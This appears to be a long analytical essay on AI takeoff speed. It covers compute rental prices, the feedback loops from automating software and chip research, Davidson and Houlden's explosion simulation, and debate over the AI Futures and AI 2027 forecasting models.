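A company that uses 1% of the world's chips can double its compute without much effect on prices, so for that company ψ is close to zero. The world as a whole has nobody to rent from. If the revenue of every chip user doubles and they all bid for the same chips, the rent doubles, and each of them ends up with the chips it had before. Better AI has then made the owners of the chips richer without adding any research. (Higher rents also give those owners a reason to build more capacity, which is a slower loop and the subject of the next section.)

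Moving existing chips between companies can still speed up the frontier. If two laboratories of equal size are making the same discoveries independently and one rents all the other's chips, its software improves about 1.5 times as fast as before at λ = 0.6. The laboratory could also outbid companies that use chips for other things, such as choosing which posts to show on social media. This works only until the laboratory has all the chips it can profitably take.

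If prices never rose and the world's stock stayed fixed at 16 million chips, OpenAI's compute could grow about ninefold before it had every chip. At r = 0.8 and θ = 0.42, its software would by then be about 190 times as efficient and would be improving 70% faster than at the start. From a starting pace of tenfold a year, this efficiency gain would take about 21 months, compared with 41 months without renting. With no chips left to rent, θ would then drop to zero and progress would begin to slow.

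### Revenue, supply and prices in 2026

The loop from revenue to compute was easy to see at Anthropic in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. It puts Anthropic's compute spending at around $3 billion in that quarter, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and it has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

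These figures don't show that revenue paid for the chips. Epoch AI notes that late in 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was an operating loss of $5.2 billion (before interest, tax and depreciation) on revenue of $4.5 billion. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* puts the combined cash burn of Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training. Investors have been covering the difference because of what they expect future models to earn. This could make θ higher than revenue alone suggests, since a promising model can attract investment before it has any customers. θ could also fall suddenly if investors lose confidence.

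For now, the supply of chips may limit growth in compute more than money does. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of compute tripled. Growth has since slowed a little, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity increased 2.6-fold over a year.

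OpenAI's compute could grow faster than the world's total because it started as a small share of it. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the total. If several large laboratories are competing for the same chips, they reach this limit sooner.

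Rental prices have already risen, although computing normally gets cheaper every year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that the rent for an H100 rose by 35% between January and October 2026. Rents rose by 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, two newer Nvidia chips.

We can apply these increases to Anthropic's spending, which grew about 3.3-fold between the first and third quarters. If Anthropic paid 35% more for each unit of compute, it got about 2.5 times as much compute. If it paid 120% more, it got only 1.5 times as much. If Anthropic's own demand had caused the price increases, ψ would be about 0.3 in the first case and 1.9 in the second. The loop stops accelerating at a ψ of 0.7, which lies between these values. But many other buyers were also pushing prices up, so neither value measures the effect of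 Anthropic's demand alone.

Published prices can also differ from what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same month, 29% above the $2.74 transaction price. Large laboratories usually sign contracts for several years, which protects them from price rises until they renew or expand. That protection may be ending for older chips. ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, a Chinese account of Nvidia's November 2026 earnings call, reports that some customers renewing multi-year contracts for H100-generation chips were paying up to twice the original price.

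On the same call, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, linked the rise in rents to cheaper AI. She said that the price of AI tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May, and that this had increased use and the demand for computing power. At prices 60% lower, a developer's revenue grows only if customers buy more than two and a half times as many tokens. Efficiency gains can therefore lower φ by cutting the price of what the laboratory sells, while the extra demand raises the price of the chips it rents.

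## Modelling reinvestment in chip design and fabrication

Rising rents give chip companies a reason to design better chips or build more factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats these as two separate feedback loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon), so the same factories produce chips that compute more. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories and do the mining and transport that supply them.

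Forethought expects both loops to close later than the software loop. Chip engineers pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and they don't work at AI laboratories, so there is less data to train an AI on. Their experiments are physical, which makes it harder to check an AI's work automatically. The production loop will probably close last because it needs advanced robots.

### How long a round takes

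Forethought estimated in March 2025 that training a new leading model takes about three months. Getting a new chip technology into existing factories takes months, and producing a useful number of the new chips takes many more. Building a new factory takes years.

These delays vary a lot within each loop. TSMC can often start printing a new Nvidia design straight away, but somebody has to build and install an improved ASML machine before it can print anything. Research on basic materials can take much longer to reach a chip. On the production side, putting the last parts into a nearly finished factory is much quicker than making the machines that make the lithography machines. Finished chips also need a data centre with electricity, and new power plants and grid connections can take years.

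In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a 2026 column, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. The stock can double in much less time than it takes to build a factory because factories begun years ago keep opening and existing ones can switch from other products to AI chips. Once AI chips take up most of the world's chipmaking capacity, the stock can't grow much faster than companies build new factories.

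A simple equation shows how much the construction delay matters. Let F be the number of factories, D the construction time, and a the number of new factories that each existing one could supply per year:

dF/dt = a × F(t − D)

The factories that open today depend on how many existed D years ago, when construction began. If F grows at a steady rate g, this becomes:

g = a × e^(−gD)

At a = 1 with no delay, the number of factories grows 2.7-fold a year. A three-year construction delay cuts this to 1.4-fold, even though each factory is just as productive. With the same delay, ten times as many robots (a = 10) would raise growth to 2.3-fold a year, which is still slower than the recent rate of doubling every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year). Once robots are plentiful, building factories faster increases growth more than adding robots does. At a = 10, cutting the delay from three years to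 one would raise growth to 5.7-fold a year.

The production loop starts slowly but has strong returns. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so r is about one before counting any improvement in the robots. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the chance that this loop alone would sustain acceleration at about 80%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. Scarce raw materials could lower the return, but Davidson and his coauthors argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed growth models and likewise concluded that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise economic growth, whereas automating research alone might not.

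### The returns to chip research

The best-known evidence on chip research comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took about 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. People often cite this figure as evidence of diminishing returns, and ideas did get harder to find. But the gains were enormous too, and we can estimate r from the two together:

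1. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014.
2. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about 4.2 doublings.
3. r = 21.5 / 4.2, or about 5.

This is far above the estimates for software, most of which lie near one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also start from an r of about 5, which they take from Davidson's earlier work on how much computation a dollar buys. They then adjust it:

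1. They lower it to 3, because they assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research and equipment the rest.
2. They double it to 6, because a laboratory with better chips can also train a more capable model.
3. They lower it to about 4, because the easier discoveries go first.
4. They lower it again, by an unstated amount, because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

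They conclude that r is still "comfortably above 1", and put the chance that this loop alone would sustain acceleration at about 65%.

The doubling in the second step is the most questionable, for the same reason as the similar doubling in Davidson and Houlden's estimate for software. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the doubling, because without it the same proportional reduction in the third step leaves r at 2.

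The 60% share matters more. Multiplying by a fixed share assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between thinking and equipment. If chip researchers need test factories and prototype machines in nearly fixed proportion to their ideas, progress from a thousandfold increase in thinking would soon reach a limit, as it would in software research with too few experiments. Even with an elasticity of one, a share of 20% instead of 60% would reduce the initial value from 5 to 1. As with software, the effects of the two inputs can't be separated using the historical record.

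### Engineers from the future

Better chips already power better tools for designing chips, as Chan and colleagues point out. A reader of Yudkowsky's blog argued that this already made Moore's law recursive. Yudkowsky (2008) responded in *Sustained Strong Recursion* by asking how much progress would slow down if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, or speed up if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that they could use them but not learn how they worked.

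He guessed that it would hardly change, with chips doubling every 19 months in the first case and every 17 in the second, instead of every 18. At the usual pace, computers become about 100 times as powerful in ten years, so his guess implies that the elasticity of chip progress with respect to the engineers' computing power is only about 0.01.

A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines and that the cost would still be a small part of its income, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new manufacturing methods might be a problem. He had never worked at Intel and offered no measurements.

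He then imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they design. The elasticity is now one, so chips that are 64 times as fast make progress 64 times as fast by the calendar. If y is the total time the engineers have experienced, and chip speed grows exponentially with y, then in suitable units:

dy/dt = e^y

As in Chalmers's speed explosion, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. Even a long period without progress would pass quickly. Suppose the engineers started running on their own chips in 2008, made progress for 12 years of experienced time, and then made none for another ten. Their chips would by then be 256 times as fast as at the start, so the ten years would last about two weeks for everybody else.

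Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic, but it shows the difference between two things that people call recursion. Engineers who run on computers get the full benefit of each improvement in chips, while those who only use computers are helped a little. AI systems that design chips are much more like the engineers who run on computers.

However, the scenario also assumes that the rest of the economy runs on the chips and that the engineers have robots that speed up as the chips do. Without this assumption, the time needed to build factories would be the main limit on progress. If a factory still takes three years to build, engineers who think 256 times as fast would experience the wait as 768 years. Yudkowsky allowed for this by suggesting that if hands and sensors are the bottleneck, the equation should use their rate of improvement instead of the chips'.

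A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin, presumably Hanson, replied that the model left out things that even the simplest growth models include.

### The breadth of manufacturing

Hanson had a more specific reason to doubt that one project could speed up its own hardware. In his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, he predicted that manufacturing plants would depend on the rest of the economy much more than people who dream of self-sufficiency imagine. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small groups that trade also improve and stay far ahead. A chip factory is an extreme case, because it buys specialised machines, chemicals and parts from companies in many countries.

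In the 2008 debate, Hanson used "aid" to mean one tool helping to improve another. Cycles of aid are common, and some sets of tools improve together quickly for a while. He thought these bursts usually end soon, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

*Seq Rerun Whither Manufacturing*, a summary of one of Hanson's posts, notes that general-purpose factories near their customers would greatly shorten the wait between an order and its delivery. An AI project with such factories could test new hardware sooner. But chip factories are large and specialised because this makes them productive, so the project might get fewer or worse chips, even if they arrived sooner.

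A factory that takes three years to build illustrates the problem of breadth. Suppose AI and robots do most kinds of work ten times as fast, but steps that make up 10% of the construction time stay as slow as before. The factory would then take about seven months to build. Even if the fast work became instantaneous, the remaining steps would still take about three and a half months.

This supports Hanson's claim that hardware progress must involve a large part of the economy. It is a weaker argument against explosive growth itself, since a whole industry can speed up together, and cutting three years to seven months would be a large change. Forethought suggests that a large software explosion could itself shorten the hardware delays, so the chip loops would start before software progress levels off.

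### Adding the two returns

Let S be software efficiency and H the computing power that a laboratory gets for a fixed budget. The number of AI researchers is proportional to S × H, and they work on both software and chips. The returns to software and chip research are r_S and r_H, respectively.

Suppose the number of AI researchers has been growing at a steady rate g. Software then improves at r_S × g and chips at r_H × g. Together, these improvements make the number of researchers grow at (r_S + r_H) × g. If the sum in brackets is larger than one, this is faster than the growth we started with. Ignoring delays, the condition for acceleration is therefore:

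r_S + r_H > 1

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use this rule to combine the loops. They put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology, and 90% when chip production is included. But the loops aren't independent. If extra intelligence doesn't help much with research, or extra computing power doesn't add much intelligence, several of the returns will be low at once.

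In one example, r_S and r_H are both 0.6, so neither loop can sustain acceleration alone, but their sum is 1.2. As before, λ is 0.6. At the start, software improves threefold a year and chip performance doubles every two years. AI takes over both kinds of research with no initial speed-up, and the laboratory's budget for chips stays the same.

In the delayed version, a new chip technology takes three years to reach the laboratory, so the improvements that arrive in the first three years are ones human engineers had already made.

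| Assumption about chips | AI labour up 1,000-fold after | AI labour up a millionfold after | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further improvement | 34 years | 570 years | keeps slowing |
| Improvement continues at the old human pace | 6.2 years | 13.8 years | settles at 2.4-fold a year |
| AI improves chips, three-year delay | 5.6 years | 9.9 years | keeps accelerating |
| AI improves chips, no delay | 3.9 years | 5.9 years | diverges after 7.9 years |

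A three-year delay removes most of the benefit of having AI design the chips for the first thousandfold gain. With this delay, AI labour grows 3.8-fold in the first year but only threefold in the third, because software progress is slowing and the AI-designed chips have not yet arrived. An observer in the third year could easily conclude that growth was fizzling out, but it then picks up and reaches sixfold a year by the tenth year.

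The delay also prevents the formula from reaching infinity in finite time. The chips available over the next three years depend on technology that already exists, and for a given supply of chips, software cannot diverge because r_S is below one. Eventually, the total number of doublings grows by a factor of r_H / (1 − r_S) every three years, which is 1.5 in this example. That factor is above one exactly when r_S and r_H sum to more than one, so a fixed delay makes the acceleration much slower without changing the threshold. If r_S alone were above one, factory delays could not stop a software explosion.

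The simple sum leaves out the experiments that software research needs. On the earlier estimates, software has a return of 0.96 when labour and compute for experiments grow together, and 0.32 when only labour grows. Better chips increase both, while better software increases only the labour. With a chip return of 0.5, the effects are:

| | From 1% better software | From 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
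| Further improvement in software | 0.32% | 0.96% |
| Further improvement in chips | 0.5% | 0.5% |

To find out whether growth accelerates, we can apply the table repeatedly, feeding each round's improvements into the next. The ratio of software to chip progress soon stabilises, and from then on each round multiplies both by the same factor, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. Here it is 1.11, so progress accelerates, even though 0.32 + 0.5 is only 0.82. On these figures, a chip return slightly over 0.41 would be enough for progress to accelerate.

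### Three larger models

Davidson published an early simulation of these loops in 2023. In his compute-centric model, software, chip performance and spending determine the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the share of tasks AI can do. AI then adds to the labour available for research on software and chips, and for the rest of the economy. Davidson's central assumptions were that full automation would take about 10^36 operations of training with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to do a fifth of the work would need about a ten-thousandth as much. The three-year transition mentioned earlier depends heavily on the second assumption. If the two training requirements were much closer together, the transition would be faster, however strong the loops were.

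Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) connects the same kind of compute-based automation to a model of the whole economy. GATE calculates how much the economy should invest in computing power, research and ordinary capital, given how much people value consumption now and later, whereas in Davidson's simulation the user mostly chooses how spending grows. Adjustment costs in the model make investment more expensive when it grows quickly, which roughly represents the difficulty of building factories quickly. Because the model's investors foresee the gains from automation, they spend far more on AI at the start than real companies did, so GATE is better suited to comparing scenarios than to forecasting dates.

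Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for acceleration in their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They model the economy as a network in which progress in one sector raises research productivity in others. Each entry in their feedback matrix measures the strength of one link, as in the table above. Links can be technological, as when better chips speed up software research, or economic, as when higher output pays for more computing power. Growth is explosive when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is high enough for the links together to overcome diminishing returns.

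Their column reports that AI would have to do only 13% of tasks in every sector for growth to become explosive. A simplified version of the condition helps to explain why the figure is so low. Let f be the share of tasks that AI does in every sector. AI labour depends on software, on chip performance per dollar, and on spending, which rises with output. A 1% increase in AI labour then has four effects:

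- It raises software by f × r_S, or about f% if r_S is one.
- It raises chip performance by f × r_H, or about 5f% on the Bloom estimate.
- It raises output by about f% by doing work that people used to do, once investment in other capital has caught up.
- It raises output by about another 0.5f% through research in the rest of the economy. The return there is only about 0.3, but higher output pays for more capital, which increases the effect.

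The effects sum to 7.5f%, and growth becomes explosive when this exceeds 1%, so f must be above 13%. Two-thirds of the total comes from chip research. In this version, automating a given share of chip research has five times the effect of automating the same share of final production, although the column gives a ratio of about ten. Growth rises steeply as f approaches the threshold. By the column's figures, automating 8% of tasks would be enough to double long-run growth.

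In the most dramatic simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output diverges within six years. In the simplified condition, software contributes 1 and the other sectors contribute 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.33, so the total of 1.33 is above the threshold. If r_S were 0.6 instead of 1, the total would be about 0.93 and there would be no explosion. If r_H were 2 instead of 5, the total would be about 1.18, still above the threshold. The result therefore depends more on the estimate for software than on the one for chips, even though chip research supplies three-quarters of the other sectors' contribution.

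Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration leaves out bottlenecks. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks to one, so scarce human labour never caps output. With a lower elasticity, growth would gradually slow, though they show that sufficiently fast automation of new tasks can offset this, much as in Tadepalli's model of research. They also warn that an economy only just above the threshold could take many decades to diverge.

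The column lists physical limits on building compute among the factors that will determine whether the process happens and how fast. The delay in bringing new chips into use matters a great deal over a period as short as six years. If a new chip technology takes three years to reach laboratories, improvements made in the last three years arrive too late to help.

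## Simulating how fast and how far progress would go

New chips take years to reach a laboratory, so for the first year or two after AI takes over the research, most of the extra progress has to come from software. We can use r to predict whether software progress accelerates at first, but not how much progress happens in a year or when it ends. To forecast those, Davidson and Houlden simulate software progress one doubling at a time, holding the stock of chips fixed.

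They find about a 60% chance that better software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into that time. A "year of progress" means what better software and more compute together achieved in a typical recent year. For scale, getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years, and getting from ChatGPT to o3 took another three.

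### The four inputs

The first input is how much faster software progress becomes when automation arrives. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the research labour. Five AI researchers surveyed expected this to speed up overall AI progress between 2-fold and 20-fold, with a geometric mean of 5. If half of progress comes from software, software progress becomes about ten times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. Other methods gave 15-fold and 21-fold. Davidson and Houlden use a deliberately cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, because weaker AI systems may already have made the easier improvements.

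The second input is r, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, based on the computer-vision data discussed earlier. With these values, r has a 58% chance of starting above one.

The third parameter, p, measures the diminishing returns to parallel labour. In the simulations, it ranges from 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3, the exponent used in the earlier worked example. At that value, doubling the number of researchers speeds up software progress by about 23%.

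The last input, the distance to the limits of software efficiency, involves the most guesswork. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first system to automate AI research takes about 10^28 operations to train, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Human learning would then be 10,000 times as efficient, though they allow for a range from a hundred to a million times.

They also think human learning could be improved a great deal. They list seven possible gains:

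- more training data for a brain of a given size (10-fold to 100,000-fold)
- a larger share of relevant data (3 to 10)
- better-quality data (3 to 300)
- freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals between distant regions (3 to 100)
- combining the best of the variation between people (3 to 10)
- a better learning algorithm (3 to 30)
- better coordination than language allows (3 to 10)

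Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives a gain of about 7,000-fold, and multiplying the high ends gives about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10^10 because some of these gains may overlap. Adding the distance from the first automated system to human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

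The largest item on the list comes from applying the Chinchilla scaling law to the brain. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second, whereas the scaling law calls for 20 pieces per connection. Nobody knows whether brains follow that law. The total is also far larger than any gain in the historical record, where the largest found was about a hundredfold in three years, for training a model to match GPT-2. Progress could therefore hit a ceiling well before six orders of magnitude, though nothing in the record shows that such a ceiling exists.

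### The algorithm

The simulation assumes that software initially doubles every three months. Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of eight or nine months for training efficiency, but Davidson and Houlden shorten it to six to include improvements made after the main training run. They then halve it to three to count gains in capability as well as efficiency, which is also why they doubled their estimate of r.

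The simulation then runs as follows:

1. Divide three months by the initial speed-up to get the length of the first doubling.
2. Double software, and add the length of that doubling to the time elapsed.
3. Multiply the length of the doubling by 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) to get the length of the next one. The multiplier is below one if r is above one.
4. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.
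5. Go back to step 2.

Davidson and Houlden repeat this many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, and record how much progress occurs within a year in each run. Software normally doubles four times a year and accounts for half of AI progress, so they count eight doublings as a full year of AI progress. A run therefore needs 24 doublings within a year to count as three years of progress, and 80 to count as ten.

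| Progress | Share of runs that fit it into one year | Share that fit it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. The runs also leave out growth in compute, which would add to progress, and deliberate pauses, which would delay it.

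### One run by hand

In a run with every input at its median, the initial speed-up is 8, so the first doubling takes three-eighths of a month, or 11.4 days. The ceiling is 11 years away, or 88 doublings, so r falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, with each doubling. The second doubling takes 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) = 0.966 times as long as the first, so it takes 11.0 days.

| Doublings completed | r | Length of the next doubling | Time elapsed |
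|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 8.9 days | 3.3 months |
| 15 | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 4.7 months |
| 20 | 0.93 | 8.9 days | 6.1 months |
| 30 | 0.79 | 12.3 days | 9.4 months |
| 40 | 0.65 | 27 days | 15 months |

Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, which counts as 4.4 years of progress. In the second year it doubles only 11 more times, which is still nearly three times as fast as before automation.

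The feedback loop contributes surprisingly little to this. Progress accelerates for less than five months, and at its fastest it is only a third faster than at the start. If software had improved at a constant eight times the old pace, it would have doubled 32 times in the year. The typical run is therefore mostly a large one-off speed-up that lasts about a year.

The decline in r matters much more. If r had stayed at 1.2, the doublings would have kept shortening and the formula would have diverged after 11 months. Davidson and Houlden chose a steady decline for convenience and say this assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might fall sooner, if further progress needs experiments too large for the available chips, or they might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. The forecast therefore depends on how r declines as well as on where the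 ceiling is.

### What changes the speed and what changes the size

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their medians. It measures speed by the progress made in the first year, and size by the total progress made before software improvement slows to its pre-automation pace. With every input at its median, the first year brings 4.4 years of progress, and the total is 6.1 years.

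| Input | Range | Progress in the first year | Total before the old pace returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1.1 to 6.7 years | 4.8 to 6.9 years |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 to 11 years | 0.8 to 10.9 years |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 years | 3.4 to 5.2 years | 3.9 to 8.1 years |
| p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 to 4.5 years | 7.2 to 5.2 years |

The initial speed-up mostly affects how fast progress goes, because doubling it halves the length of every step and software follows the same path in half the time. The distance to the ceiling mostly affects how far progress goes, since a limit several years away hardly slows the first few months. The parameter r strongly affects both. When p is high, progress speeds up and slows down more sharply, and at the median r these effects nearly cancel over the first year.

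As in the earlier worked example, a loop below the threshold can reach a given amount of progress sooner than one above it if it starts faster. Three years of progress take about seven months with an initial speed-up of 32 and r = 0.8, but nearly two and a half years with an initial speed-up of 2 and r = 1.2.

For a simulation run to fit ten years of progress into one, the ceiling must be at least ten years of progress away and r must stay high for most of that distance. Davidson and Houlden think each condition is plausible but the two are unlikely to occur together. Fitting thirty years into one would require either a ceiling about 30 orders of magnitude away or a new approach to AI that achieves far more with the same effective compute.

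They also tested a version in which AI's contribution starts at 10% and grows over five years, instead of arriving all at once. The chance of three years of progress in one year stays at about 60%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. Because this version starts from less advanced software, they gave it a higher r and a more distant ceiling. They suspect that those changes caused most of the increase, so it is weak evidence for a more dramatic explosion.

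### The time it takes to train a new model

With r at 3.6 and the other inputs at their medians, software would at one point double every 19 minutes. No laboratory could use improvements at that rate if it had to train a new model to benefit from them, because training a leading model from scratch takes months.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge this delay but argue that possible workarounds could still allow runaway progress. A separate Forethought research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), examines whether retraining would stop the acceleration or only delay it. The main workaround is for a laboratory to use part of each improvement in training efficiency to shorten its training runs, since a more efficient method can produce either a better model in the same time or an equally good one in less time.

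Davidson and Houlden's simulation accounts for training time by assuming that it has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and that halving it uses up one doubling of software. They roughly estimate that without this constraint, the pace in an explosion would double after every five doublings of software, so with it the pace doubles after every six. Progress still accelerates, but more slowly. It also slows down more gradually later, because the laboratory can return to longer training runs. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 19%, and the chance of three years in one hardly changes.

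If each new model also has to be larger, training runs get shorter only if efficiency grows by a larger factor than the effective compute each model needs. Suppose a training run takes three months on a fixed stock of chips, and methods become ten times as efficient before the next run. The next run takes six weeks if the new model needs five times the effective compute, three months if it needs ten times as much, and six months if it needs twenty times as much. Davidson and Houlden assume that five of every six doublings in efficiency go into better models and the sixth into shorter runs, so runs do get shorter under their assumption. A laboratory could also keep its runs short by making each model a smaller step up from the last.

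The workaround fails if the next model needs more physical computation even after all efficiency improvements. This could happen if the best new methods only work at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this was true of some past methods. If every model needs three times as much computation as the last, training runs on the same chips take three months, then nine, then 27. A model with more parameters also usually takes more compute to run, so the laboratory can run fewer AI researchers.

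Training runs can't become arbitrarily short either, because each training step builds on the one before. In the simulation with r = 3.6, the retraining adjustment only lengthens the fastest doubling from 19 minutes to about 50. At that pace, a training run that took a month at the start would have to finish in just over two hours. This is a reason to trust the forecast for ten years of progress less than the one for three. Two-thirds of the simulations that fit ten years of progress into one year also fit it into four months, which requires a doubling every day and a half on average. Fitting three years of progress into one year requires a doubling only every 15 days.

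### Modelling research taste

The *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, divides AI research into coding and research taste, meaning the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. In the model, AI systems that code faster let a laboratory run experiments sooner, but this helps less and less as the laboratory runs short of compute for experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep helping when compute is scarce.

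The model has three stages:

1. AI improves until it can replace a project's entire coding staff. The model predicts when this will happen by extending METR's time-horizon trend, with adjustments for the growth of compute and labour and for the help that AI already gives.
2. AI goes on to match the taste of the best human researcher, at which point it can do all the research.
3. AI improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. The model defines this as exceeding the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

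The project's counterpart to the r > 1 condition is a "taste-only singularity". It assumes that compute and coding stop improving once AI does all the research. Better taste still speeds up research, which improves software, which improves taste again. The singularity occurs if each doubling of the research speed-up then takes less time than the last. This depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute. The project estimates how quickly taste improves from how much the best human researchers outperform typical ones per experiment, and from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

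With the median estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, and there is no singularity. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In 17% of simulations, each doubling takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the last, as in the project's earlier takeoff model. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take nearly four years in the median case and about 17 months at a ratio of 0.7.

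Takeoff can still be fairly quick without a singularity, because compute keeps growing in this model and coding continues to help. In 26% of simulations, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in under a year, and in 43% it does so in under three years. Lifland's own estimates are 30% and 60%. He raises the second figure more because the model omits the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy, which he thinks could make a substantial difference within a few years. He also expects laboratories with abundant AI labour to choose research that needs fewer experiments.

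In January 2026 the project corrected an error in its comparison with the earlier takeoff model, which made the new model's takeoff slightly slower. The corrected version gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old model's median. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculated a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that median, but their simulation holds compute fixed, so the two figures are hard to compare. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in December 2025 that disagreements about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about the value of any parameter. He did not expect much new evidence on takeoff speed within the following year.

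### Acceleration built into the curve

*AI 2027* also came with a timelines model, which forecast when AI would take over coding and so when a takeoff could begin. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or nearly so, though Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by publication.

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a blogger and computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. In the simpler version of the model, an AI system's time horizon starts at 15 minutes (for an 80% success rate) and first doubles in 4.5 months. In a little under half of the simulations, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The lengths of all the doublings then have a finite sum:

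4.5 / 0.10 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. titotal points out that a system starting with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day. The date depends heavily on the 10% figure, which the original model treated as certain with little justification. At 5% the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and at 15% after 30.

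This is the same arithmetic as in the research equation with r above one, but in that equation the acceleration comes from a feedback loop whose strength researchers can try to estimate. The timelines model assumed that doublings would get shorter even without help from AI, then added that help on top, so even the simulations labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially. titotal also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data. Both matched the past about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

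AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the accelerating curve. It mainly argues that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because the measure is based on how long humans take. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The response also argues that long projects depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than extending it from one minute to two.

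They answer the nanosecond example by saying that a less capable system should also start with a longer doubling time. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each takes 10% less time than the last and the doubling time reaches 4.5 months at the 15-minute horizon, the first doubling takes about 16 years and all 36 take about 160 years. This removes the absurd result, but leaves open whether 10% is right and whether the acceleration begins at 15 minutes or only at much longer horizons. Lifland's intuition was that the acceleration would become substantial somewhere between weeks and months, and that the chosen curve was too aggressive at short horizons.

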